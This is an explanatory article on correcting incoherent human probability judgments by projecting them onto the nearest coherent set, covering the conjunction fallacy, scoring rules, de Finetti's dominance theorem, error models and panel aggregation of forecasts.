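# Correcting incoherent human probability judgments, and whether coherence can stand in for ground truth

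## What coherent probabilities are and how an incoherent set is corrected

Coherentization corrects contradictory probability judgments about logically related claims by replacing them with the nearest numbers that obey the rules of probability. Suppose an argument rests on two subclaims, and a person gives subclaim A a probability of 0.9, subclaim B 0.8, and the combined claim "A and B" 0.85. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the set is inconsistent because "A and B" is true only when B is true, so it cannot be more probable than B.

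Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and they find it in experts as well as lay people. Researchers can detect it without knowing whether A or B is true, so they have asked how far coherence can stand in for a known answer when correcting people's judgments or deciding whose judgments to trust.

### Possible worlds and the coherent set

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. In the notation of *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), numbers f₁ to fₙ for events E₁ to Eₙ are coherent if a single probability measure μ satisfies fᵢ = μ(Eᵢ) for every i.

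To check a set of numbers against this definition, we list the possible worlds, which are all the combinations of true and false that logic permits. In each world, a true claim gets a 1 and a false claim gets a 0. Three unrelated claims would have eight possible worlds, but A, B and "A and B" have only four, because whether A and B are each true determines whether "A and B" is true.

| World | A | B | A and B | Weight that 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 would require |
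|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only B true | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

A probability distribution assigns each world a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. The coherent sets are therefore exactly the weighted averages of the rows, a result that Predd and colleagues credit to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The opening example is incoherent because matching its numbers requires a weight of −0.05 for the world in which only B is true, as the last column of the table shows.

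Geometrically, each row is a point in a space with one dimension for each claim, and the weighted averages of the rows fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, draw this polytope for the claims "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". With three claims and four possible worlds, it is a tetrahedron. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the three claims, in that order, its four faces correspond to the inequalities c ≥ 0, c ≤ a, c ≤ b and c ≥ a + b − 1.

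Together, the four inequalities require the probability of a conjunction, c, to lie between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). The opening example breaks the upper limit. The lower limit comes from adding the probabilities of failure. If A fails with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2, at least one fails with probability at most 0.3, so both hold with probability at least 0.7. A person who gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8 may therefore give "A and B" anything from 0.7 to 0.8. If A and B are independent, the right answer is the product, 0.72, but coherence does not require independence.

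The probabilities of a claim and its complement must also sum to 1, so a person who gives A 0.9 must give "not A" 0.1. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their probabilities, a rule called additivity. If a set of mutually exclusive claims covers every possibility, exactly one of them is true in each world, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Collins, Mandel and colleagues call this requirement unitarity in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*.

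A classic argument for obeying these rules uses bets. Suppose the person in the example trades tickets at prices equal to their stated probabilities. They pay 0.85 for a ticket worth 1 if "A and B" is true, and charge 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if B is true. They are then down 0.05 and can't recover it, because whenever the ticket they bought pays 1, they owe 1 on the ticket they sold. The Dutch Book Theorem generalizes this result. In the version Hess and Levine prove, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of such bets guarantees a loss.

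If every member of a panel is coherent, the plain average of their numbers is coherent too, because the set of coherent probabilities is convex and an average of points in a convex set stays in the set. One incoherent member can make the average incoherent. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an invented panel of three in which Alice and Bob are coherent and Chris rates one claim at 0.95, another at 0.00 and their conjunction at 0.60. The panel's average is 0.10 for the second claim and about 0.27 for the conjunction, so averaging shrinks Chris's error but still rates the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts.

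### Why people are incoherent

One cause of incoherence is the unpacking effect, the tendency to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description that lists car accidents, homicide, suicide and fires brings more to mind than "unnatural death" does, though both may describe the same event. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts two earlier experiments in which undergraduates judged the chance of terrorism, either as a single event or split into acts by Al Qaeda and acts by operatives unaffiliated with it. The total for the two parts averaged 2.4 times the figure for the whole.

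The survey *Medicine in words and numbers* found something similar with diagnoses. Participants assessed lists of mutually exclusive diagnoses that together covered every possibility, so their answers should have summed to 100%. The totals exceeded 100% in all three cases with multiple diagnoses, whichever response scale participants used, and the excess grew when the list split a compound option into its components.

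Unpacking an event into its components can also lower its estimated probability. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people judge probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. The description "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" may help someone think of lawyers and so raise the estimate. If the listed components are rare, the person tries to think of cases that are hard to bring to mind, and the estimate drops.

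A second cause is noise. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that people reason by the rules of probability, but with random error. In their model, a person counts remembered cases and misreads each one with some probability d. If the person's underlying probability for A is P(A), the average estimate is (1 − 2d)P(A) + d, which is closer to 0.5 than P(A) is. Suppose d is 0.1 and the underlying probabilities of three exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average estimates are then 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18, which sum to 1.10. The total exceeds 1 because the noise raises the two smaller probabilities by a combined 0.12 and lowers the largest by only 0.02.

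With only two complementary claims, the gains and losses cancel and the average total is exactly 1. Each additional hypothesis raises the average total by d. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives the same pattern from a sampling model and reports that it matches the data, where the excess of the parts over the whole grows with the number of parts. However, some of the studies of complementary pairs that Mandel and colleagues review found totals close to 1, while others found totals below 1.

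Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy if we also assume that a conjunction is harder to evaluate and so carries more noise. Suppose B has an underlying probability of 0.2 and "A and B" one of 0.18, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The average estimates are then 0.26 for B and about 0.31 for the conjunction. This pull towards the middle cannot explain the opening example, because all the numbers there are high and extra noise would on average lower the estimate for the conjunction. Variation from one question to the next can explain it. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a person is unlikely to recall the same set of cases for each question, and answers based on different small samples will seldom be coherent.

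Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that some incoherence is worth accepting. Someone who has seen a single throw at a coconut shy, which hit the coconut and knocked it off, could report the raw frequencies: 1 for "hit", 1 for "hit and knocked off", and 0 for "hit and not knocked off". Those estimates are coherent but far too extreme for one observation. Someone who hedges by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count would report 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These estimates are incoherent, because the last two add up to 1 rather than 2/3, but they will usually be closer to the truth. If this is how people work, a less coherent set of estimates can be more accurate, and any use of coherence as a sign of accuracy has to allow for that.

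Averaging judgments across a group tends to cancel random scatter, because the scatter differs from person to person. The pull towards 0.5 remains however many people join the panel, because it is a systematic error that, like the unpacking effect, shifts most people's judgments in the same direction.

A third cause is that some people answer 0.5 when they mean "I don't know", which has little to do with reasoning about probability. Mandel and colleagues call the result the "fifty-fifty blip", a term from earlier work by Bruine de Bruin and others. Answering 0.5 to each of four exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses is incoherent, because the probabilities sum to 2 instead of 1. But answering 0.5 to both a claim and its complement is coherent, and so is answering 0.5 to A, to B and to "A and B". A coherence check can therefore detect this kind of non-answer only if the questioner asks about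 a set of claims that can't all have probability 0.5.

### Finding the nearest coherent set

The rule that judgments be replaced by the nearest coherent set is the coherent approximation principle (CAP), which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed for combining the judgments of a panel. It applies equally to one person. Let p₁ to pₙ be the stated probabilities. The task is to find coherent numbers y₁ to yₙ that make

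(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²

as small as possible. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is the projection of the stated point onto the polytope. If the stated point already lies inside, it stays where it is. If not, there is always exactly one nearest coherent point. Two different coherent points at the same smallest distance would have a midpoint that is also coherent and is nearer than either, which is a contradiction.

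Predd and colleagues give a statistical reason for using squared distance. If a person's numbers are coherent probabilities plus unbiased random noise that follows a bell curve, the projection is the most likely set of underlying probabilities. The psychology above only partly supports this assumption. Scatter from small samples is roughly that kind of noise, but the effect of unpacking is not, and neither is an answer of 0.5 that stands for ignorance. A second reason for using squared distance is that the projected numbers always have a lower squared error than the originals, whatever turns out to be true.

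In the opening example, the stated numbers break only one of the four inequalities, c ≤ b, so the nearest coherent point lies on the face where b and c are equal, at a shared value t. The first number isn't involved in the conflict and stays at 0.9, so we only need to minimise (0.8 − t)² + (0.85 − t)². Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 0.825, the midpoint, and the corrected set is 0.9, 0.825 and 0.825. This set also satisfies the other inequalities, since 0.825 is below 0.9 and above 0.9 + 0.825 − 1 = 0.725. The weights on the worlds are now 0.825 for both true, 0.075 for only A, 0 for only B and 0.1 for neither.

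The correction moves B and "A and B" by equal amounts. Lowering "A and B" to 0.8 or raising B to 0.85, with the other number left alone, would also have been coherent, but either would have meant a larger total squared change. The calculation doesn't account for which number the person thought hard about. If the analyst has outside reason to trust one number more, they can give its squared term a larger weight, and the projection will then move that number less.

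In the second example, a person assigns three exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, which sum to 1.45. If the only requirement is that the numbers sum to 1, subtracting a third of the excess, 0.15, from each gives the nearest set, which is 0.75, 0.35 and −0.10. But a probability can't be negative, and replacing −0.10 with zero without changing the other two would leave a total of 1.10.

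*Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that the right procedure is to shift all the numbers by the same amount, set any that fall below zero to zero, and choose the shift so that the results sum to 1. To find the shift, one sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and checks how many can stay positive. Shifting all three numbers to sum to 1 would put the smallest at −0.10, so it is set to zero. The other two sum to 1.4, so each must fall by 0.2. The corrected set is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

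So a hypothesis that the person thought unlikely but possible now has a probability of zero. The zero results from measuring distance by squares, and other measures behave differently. Most people would first try dividing each number by the total of 1.45, which gives roughly 0.62, 0.34 and 0.03. That set is coherent and keeps the third hypothesis above zero, but it is further from the stated numbers in the least-squares sense. Hess and Levine also study a distance based on logarithms (the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence), under which the correction multiplies the odds of every hypothesis by the same factor. For this example it gives about 0.74, 0.24 and 0.02. An analyst who will later treat a zero as proof of impossibility has a good reason to prefer this correction.

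Correcting larger sets of claims requires a computer. The standard tool is quadratic programming, a family of methods for minimising squared distances under linear constraints. It works well for a few claims at a time, but n basic claims can produce as many as 2ⁿ possible worlds. Predd and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Even checking whether a set is coherent can require finding out whether complicated logical formulas can all be true at once.

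### Measuring incoherence and measuring error

The incoherence distance measures how incoherent the person was. It is the straight-line distance between the stated probabilities and their projection, or the square root of the sum of squares above, and it is zero for a coherent set. For the opening example it is √(0.025² + 0.025²), or about 0.035, and for the three hypotheses it is about 0.29. Chris, whose 0.95, 0.00 and 0.60 become 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30, has a distance of about 0.42. Mandel and colleagues give an example with four hypotheses at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which become 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25 at a distance of 0.10. The person who answers 0.5 four times has a distance of 0.50. Each claim can add to the sum, so the distance tends to grow with the length of the list, and comparisons between people are fair only when they all answered sets of the same shape.

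Accuracy is separate from coherence, and measuring it requires ground truth, the correct answer to score a judgment against. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), summed or averaged over claims. Lower scores are better. Predd and colleagues give the example of a person who assigns 0.6 to an event E and 0.9 to a broader event F that includes it. If F happens and E does not, the total score is (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.37.

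People minimize their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Scores with this property are called proper. For example, a person who believes E has a 0.6 chance expects a score of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Absolute error is not proper when the target is a yes-or-no outcome. The same person expects an error of 0.48 if they report 0.6, 0.47 if they report 0.65, and 0.40 if they report 1.

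Several of the main experiments nonetheless use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between the stated probabilities and the correct values. Collins and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that there is no single right scoring rule, and that the choice should depend on whether large mistakes should be penalized more than proportionately. The objection about exaggeration also does not apply when the correct value is a probability calculated from given statistics with Bayes' theorem, because absolute error is then smallest at that value.

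The two measures can give different results for the same correction, so a reported gain in accuracy depends partly on which one the researchers chose. Suppose that A and B in the opening example both turn out to be true. Replacing the stated numbers with 0.9, 0.825 and 0.825 lowers the summed Brier score from 0.0725 to 0.07125. The MAE stays at 0.15, because the probability of B moves as far towards the truth as the probability of "A and B" moves away from it.

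Both measures require ground truth, whereas the incoherence distance requires only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the claims. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides between them. Debate is meant for questions too hard for the judge to settle alone, and many of these have no known answer against which to score the decision.

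## What the correction guarantees and what it leaves untouched

Coherentization, which replaces an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set, is guaranteed to improve the summed Brier score whichever claims turn out to be true. Predd and colleagues trace this result to de Finetti and extend it from the Brier score to a wide class of scoring rules. But the guarantee covers only the total error over all the claims, and the guaranteed gain can be tiny compared with the error that remains.

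### The dominance theorem

Suppose event F includes event E, and a person gives E a probability of 0.95 and F 0.55. Predd and colleagues calculate that the total Brier penalty is 0.205 if both events happen, 1.105 if only F happens and 1.205 if neither does. The person in the earlier Brier score example, who gave E 0.6 and F 0.9, would have penalties of 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17. The second pair of probabilities dominates the first, meaning its penalty is lower in all three cases.

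For any incoherent set of probabilities, the theorem guarantees a coherent set that dominates it. The theorem also guarantees that no other set does at least as well as a given coherent set in every world.

The theorem holds for any scoring rule that meets three conditions:

- The rule is strictly proper, so stating any probability other than the one a person believes raises their expected penalty.
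- The penalty changes continuously with the stated probability, without sudden jumps.
- The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate claims.

The Brier score meets all three conditions. So does the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln p for a true claim and −ln(1 − p) for a false one, even though the penalty is infinite when a true claim was given probability zero. Each claim may also have its own proper rule. If the rule allows other answers to tie with the honest one, the theorem guarantees only that some coherent set of probabilities scores no worse than the incoherent set in any world. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous rules.

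The second part of the theorem is that, given two different coherent sets of judgments, each scores better than the other in at least one possible world. The theorem is therefore a reason to abandon an incoherent set, but it can't show which coherent set is closest to the truth.

### Why the squared error always falls

For squared error the proof is geometric. Let p be the point given by the stated probabilities, y its projection onto the coherent set, and v the point of 1s and 0s for the actual world. A small step from y straight towards v ends at another coherent point, because y and v are both coherent and the coherent set is convex. That point can't be nearer to p than y is, because y is the nearest coherent point.

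It follows that the angle at y, between the line to p and the line to v, is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short enough step towards v would also have brought us closer to p. In a right-angled triangle, the square of the longest side equals the sum of the squares of the other two, and a wider angle makes the longest side longer still. So

|p − v|² ≥ |p − y|² + |y − v|².

The left side is the total squared error of the stated probabilities. On the right, |y − v|² is the total squared error after the correction, and |p − y|² is the squared incoherence distance. The correction therefore lowers the total squared error by at least the squared incoherence distance.

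Both examples from the background section satisfy the inequality. In the first, the correction changed 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 to 0.9, 0.825 and 0.825. In the second, it changed 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

| Example | What is true | Squared error before | Squared error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, "A and B" | Both A and B | 0.0725 | 0.07125 | 0.00125 |
| | Only A | 1.3725 | 1.37125 | 0.00125 |
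| | Only B | 1.5725 | 1.52125 | 0.05125 |
| | Neither | 2.1725 | 2.17125 | 0.00125 |
| Three hypotheses | The first | 0.2625 | 0.18 | 0.0825 |
| | The second | 1.0625 | 0.98 | 0.0825 |
| | The third | 1.9625 | 1.58 | 0.3825 |

The squared incoherence distances are 0.00125 and 0.0825, and in each case the correction reduces the total squared error by at least that much. The reduction is larger if only B is true, because the correction then moves both numbers towards the truth. The last row is more surprising, since the correction cuts the probability of the third hypothesis, which is true, from 0.05 to zero. That raises the error on this hypothesis by 0.0975, but lowering the other two probabilities removes 0.48, so the total error still falls.

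The proof requires only that v is coherent, so it also works if v is a list of correct probabilities, such as those that Bayes' theorem gives for a puzzle with known statistics.

### The visible and hidden parts of the error

The inequality splits the error of an incoherent set of judgments into two parts. We can calculate the first, the squared incoherence distance, without ground truth, but we need ground truth to calculate the rest.

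In the first example, the visible part is 0.00125, while the error after correction could range from about 0.07 to 2.17, depending on which claims are true. If both A and B are true, the correction removes less than 2% of the original error. The person with three hypotheses was much more incoherent, and the correction removes 31% of the error if the first hypothesis is true and 8% if the second is. Someone who doesn't know which claims are true can calculate the guaranteed gain but not what share of the error it is.

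A set of judgments contains at least as much error as its incoherence reveals, so a large incoherence distance proves that the error is large. A small distance does not rule out a large error. For example, a person who is certain of A, B and "A and B" has an incoherence distance of zero, but if A and B are both false, their squared error is 3, the largest possible for three claims. Coherent people might still tend to be more accurate, but only experiments can show that.

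The theorem guarantees that correcting a person's incoherent probabilities improves their total Brier score, so an experiment that finds this improvement adds only a measurement of its size. Finding that the correction improves some other measure, or that coherent people deserve more weight, would go beyond what the theorem proves.

### Where the guarantee stops

The correction can make the probability of an individual claim less accurate. In the first example it raises B from 0.8 to 0.825. If B is false, the squared error on B rises from 0.64 to about 0.68. The total squared error still falls, because "A and B" is then false too and its probability has dropped. If some claims matter more than others, the analyst can give them more weight in the score. As long as the projection uses the same weights, the guarantee then applies to the weighted total, but still not to any one claim.

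The guarantee also doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a person gives A 0.55 and "not A" 0.65, and the correction changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. If A is true, the total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605. But the probability of A is now below 0.5, so anyone who acts on A only when its probability exceeds 0.5 would wrongly decide not to act.

Absolute error can rise as well. Suppose four exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses each have a correct probability of 0.25, and a person states 0.65, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. These numbers sum to 1.4, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from each and gives 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The total squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.12, but the total absolute error rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the MAE from 0.10 to 0.15. The correction reduces the one large error by 0.1 but adds an error of 0.1 to each of the three numbers that were exactly right. This lowers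 the total squared error because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

With yes-or-no outcomes, absolute error and squared error can disagree about which set of probabilities is more accurate, whatever the outcome. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* compares two sets of probabilities for the six faces of a fair die. One gives each face 1/6, and the other gives each face zero, which is incoherent because one face must come up. Whichever face comes up, the total absolute error is 1 for the zeros and 10/6 for the sixths. So if a person states six zeros, the least-squares correction changes each to 1/6, which is certain to increase the absolute error and to reduce the squared error from 1 to 5/6. Joyce takes the example as a reason to reject absolute error as a general measure of accuracy. An experiment that reports an improvement in MAE therefore has a real finding, because the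 correction could have made MAE worse.

A more practical risk is that the analyst gets the logical relations wrong. The proof assumes that the analyst's list of possible worlds includes the actual one. Suppose a person gives each of three suspects a probability of 0.2 because they think someone else may be guilty. These numbers are coherent, but an analyst who wrongly assumes that one of the three did it will raise each to 1/3, which rules out anyone else. If a fourth person did it, the correction raises the total squared error from 0.12 to 0.33.

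Leaving out a true relation is much safer than adding a false one. In their earlier paper on panels, Predd and colleagues avoid the computation needed to check a large set of claims at once by dividing it into small overlapping groups, such as a conjunction and its two parts. Their algorithm projects each group in turn and repeats the cycle. They prove that no step raises the total Brier score, whatever turns out to be true. This holds even if the groups cover only some of the logical relations and the final numbers are not fully coherent. An analyst who isn't sure whether one claim implies another is therefore safer leaving that constraint out.

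### Conditional probabilities

The proof also requires the coherent set to be convex, and conditional probabilities can break that condition. The probability of "A and B" must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. If a person assigns probabilities of 0.9 to A, 0.1 to B given A, and 0.09 to "A and B", the three judgments are coherent. In the same order, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.09 are also coherent. The midpoint of the two sets of judgments is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09, which is incoherent because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25. The coherent points form a curved surface, so a straight line between two of them can leave it.

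When the coherent sets of probabilities form a curved surface, moving to the nearest one can increase the error. Suppose the correct probabilities for two independent events and their conjunction are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.09, and a person states 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09. The nearest coherent set is about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.20, which raises the squared distance from the correct probabilities from 0.32 to about 0.34. The person had the conjunction right, and the correction changed it to fit two numbers that were badly wrong.

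The guarantee still applies if every probability is conditional on the same evidence, as when intelligence analysts judge several hypotheses from one set of facts. Those probabilities obey the same rules as unconditional ones, so the set of coherent judgments is convex.

### Matching the distance to the score

Least squares carries its guarantee for squared error. For another scoring rule, the analyst needs a different definition of "nearest". Hess and Levine give the general recipe. Let s(1, p) be the penalty for stating p if the claim is true, and s(0, p) the penalty if it is false. The matching distance between a stated probability p and a corrected probability y is

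ℓ(y, p) = y[s(1, p) − s(1, y)] + (1 − y)[s(0, p) − s(0, y)].

This is the extra penalty a person should expect for stating p when the probability is really y. For the Brier score, it is (y − p)². For the logarithmic score, it is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence from the background section. The analyst finds the coherent set of probabilities that minimizes the sum of these distances over the claims. That minimum is the guaranteed gain under the chosen score, just as the squared incoherence distance is for squared error. Predd and colleagues prove this by showing that every matching distance obeys an inequality of the same form as the one for triangles.

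Correcting with one distance and scoring with another can make a forecast worse. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an expert, Amira, who assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic in a particular year and 0.1 to no pandemic. Least squares adds 0.2 to each number, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Using another common distance, the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, means dividing each number by their total, giving about 0.83 and 0.17. If there is no pandemic, the total Brier penalty is 1.06 for Amira's original numbers, 0.98 after least squares and 1.39 after rescaling. If there is a pandemic, rescaling does best because it gives the pandemic the highest probability.

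Least squares has the opposite problem under the logarithmic score. It lowers the probability of the third hypothesis in the earlier example to zero, so if that hypothesis is true, the penalty rises from about 6.0 to infinity. The matching correction sets that probability to just under 0.02, which reduces the penalty to about 5.7.

Joyce discusses an objection by Aaron Bronfman that arises from this dependence on the score. Every reasonable scoring rule may favor some coherent set of probabilities over a person's incoherent one, but different rules may favor different sets. If so, any particular correction might increase the person's error under one of the rules, and a person who doesn't know which rule is right can't be sure that any correction is an improvement. Joyce replies that the objection fails if one rule is correct in each context, even if we don't know which. That may be enough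 to show that incoherence is a defect, but an analyst still has to pick a scoring rule before producing corrected numbers.

### Modeling the judge's errors

Least squares treats every stated number as equally reliable. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) starts from a model of how the errors arise. It assumes that the person has an underlying set of coherent probabilities and that each stated number equals the underlying one plus some error. The analyst uses the laws of probability to estimate the underlying set. The paper compares this to a surveyor using the laws of geometry to find better estimates when measured angles and distances contradict one another because of measurement error.

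If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and the analyst starts with no strong view of the underlying numbers, the best estimate comes from weighted least squares, which divides each squared change by the variance of that judgment's error. Predd and colleagues point out that the coherent approximation principle is the special case in which all the variances are equal.

In the first example, suppose the person has studied B carefully, so that the standard deviation of the error is 0.05, but has only glanced at "A and B", where it is 0.10. The variances are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the correction splits the gap of 0.05 in that ratio. B rises by 0.01, "A and B" falls by 0.04, and they meet at 0.81 instead of 0.825.

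If the model is right, this estimate is better than the unweighted one, but it is no longer guaranteed to improve the ordinary Brier score. If A and B are both true, the total squared error rises from 0.0725 to 0.0822. The guarantee now applies only to a score that gives B four times the weight of "A and B". An analyst must therefore choose between a small, certain improvement and a possibly larger one that depends on having judged the person's errors correctly.

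Those judgments are hard to make. Lindley and colleagues asked one person for the probabilities of five causes of his own death, with a range around each number. They treated wider ranges as signs of larger errors, so the correction changed those numbers more. They admit that no one has yet shown whether people can supply such information for realistic problems. They think that simply asking people to resolve their own contradictions would often work, but they argue that a model directs attention to the information a good correction needs.

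### How much noise the correction removes

The model also shows how much the correction helps when the errors are random. Suppose a person's underlying probability for A is π. They state a = π + e₁ for A and b = 1 − π + e₂ for "not A", where the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The two numbers exceed 1 by e₁ + e₂. The correction subtracts half of the excess from each, so the corrected probability of A is

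a − (e₁ + e₂)/2 = π + (e₁ − e₂)/2.

The variance of the remaining error is (σ² + σ²)/4 = σ²/2, which is half the original variance. The correction in effect averages two estimates of the same probability, a and 1 − b.

The correction helps less as the number of hypotheses grows. With n exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, it subtracts the average error from every probability. Lindley and colleagues find that this reduces the error variance from σ² to (1 − 1/n)σ², ignoring cases where a corrected probability would fall below zero. That is a reduction of a quarter with four hypotheses and a tenth with ten. The reduction is limited because the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 reveals only the part of the noise that changes their sum.

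All this depends on the errors being independent. If e₁ and e₂ have correlation ρ, the remaining variance is σ²(1 − ρ)/2. When ρ is −1, the variance stays at σ² and the correction achieves nothing. This happens when a person answers the second question by subtracting their first answer from 1. Their answers always sum to 1, but the second adds no information. If the person instead overstates both probabilities by the same amount, ρ is 1 and the correction removes the whole error.

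Lindley and colleagues use a question about whether the United States would have an energy crisis within ten years to show how much shared error can matter. A person gives the crisis a probability of 0.7. They also give it 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy arrive and 0.8 if they don't, and the chance of the new methods is known to be 0.5. The last three numbers imply 0.65, and combining this with the direct answer gives 0.67. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a third of the variance of the direct answer. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 0.67 but has two-thirds of the variance. The stated probabilities are the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from them which case applies.

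### Errors that are themselves coherent

The correction can't detect or reduce an error that leaves a person's probabilities coherent. For example, if the correct probabilities of three hypotheses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a person states 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the projection leaves the stated probabilities unchanged.

Many systematic errors are a mixture of the two kinds. In the background section's example, a noisy memory turned underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into average estimates of 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18. These sum to 1.10, which reveals part of the error, and the correction changes them to about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.15. If the underlying probabilities are also the correct ones, the total squared error falls from 0.0084 to 0.0051, even though the estimate for the most likely hypothesis moves further from its correct value. The remaining error is coherent: the estimates are too close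 together, with the most likely hypothesis too low and the least likely too high.

Correcting errors in coherent judgments requires information about how a person's statements relate to the facts. Lindley and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who always says 0.6 before a rainy day and 0.4 before a dry one. Coherentization doesn't change these forecasts because they are already coherent, but anyone who knows the forecaster's record can treat a forecast of 0.6 as certain rain.

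The same approach works when the record is less perfect. In another example, a person assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.3 to "not A". Reconciling the two numbers, this time on a log-odds scale, puts A at 0.65. The analyst then adds an assumption about how confident this person tends to be when such claims are true and when they are false, which raises the estimate to 0.77. Reconciling the numbers requires only the rules of probability, but the second adjustment requires evidence of the person's past accuracy, which has to come from questions with known answers.

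## Weather, sports, economic and election forecasts

Researchers first tried coherentization on weather forecasts. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked undergraduates to estimate the chances of simple and compound weather events. None of the students gave a coherent set of answers. A computer search for the coherent distribution nearest to each student's estimates found close approximations, which were reliably more accurate than the original estimates on the quadratic (Brier) score.

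The search corrected each student's judgments separately, so the gain did not come from pooling. The direction of the gain was already guaranteed, so the study is mainly useful for showing that every student was incoherent once the questions included compound events, and that small changes were enough to make their judgments coherent.

### From one person to a panel

In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) extended the idea to panels whose members judge different but overlapping events. One analyst might estimate the chance that a share price rises, and another the chance that it rises while the economy grows. The coherent approximation principle (CAP) combines everyone's judgments in a single list and finds the coherent set of probabilities nearest to it.

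Disagreement then counts as incoherence, because an event can't have two probabilities. If two people give the same event 0.4 and 0.8, the nearest shared value is 0.6. Moving both judgments to 0.6 lowers the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it doesn't. So for a single event, the CAP is just averaging. Predd and colleagues point out that it also gives the equal-weight average whenever all the members are coherent and judge the same events.

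If members judge different events, the plain average can be incoherent even though every member is coherent. In an example from the same paper, Alice gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.20, Bob gives A 0.60 and "A and B" 0.40, and Chris gives both B and "A and B" zero. The averages are 0.675 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for "A and B", so the conjunction is more probable than B. The CAP changes the last two averages to 0.15.

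A panel using the CAP can therefore let its members skip questions. The 2008 article *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents this as a main advantage over plain averaging, because experts may prefer to judge only the events they feel comfortable with. Skipping also lets people express ignorance without answering 0.5. However, in the five data sets that Predd and colleagues analyzed in their earlier paper, each person received a random selection of events, so those data can't show how well the method works when people choose to skip the questions they find hard.

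### Repairing small groups of events in turn

Osherson and Vardi tried the CAP on forecasts by 47 MBA students at Rice University about ten stocks in the third quarter of 2000. Each student judged 10 basic events and 24 compound ones, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The questions drew on 30 basic events in all. If every combination of these is possible, there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) possible worlds. An exact quadratic program would need a variable for the weight of each one.

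Osherson and Vardi instead used simulated annealing, a random search that at first accepts some changes for the worse and gradually stops doing so. This took hours. Predd and colleagues cut the time to about ten seconds by taking advantage of the fact that each compound event had only two parts. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the panel's judgments in one list. If several people judged the same event, replace their numbers with the average and record how many people it represents.
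2. Divide the list into small overlapping groups. A group contains either a basic event and its negation, or a compound event and its two parts.
3. Take the first group and replace its numbers with the nearest coherent ones. Weight each squared change by the number of people behind that judgment, and leave the rest of the list alone.
4. Repair the next group, starting from the numbers as they now stand, and continue to the end of the list.
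5. Return to the first group and repeat the whole cycle until the numbers settle.

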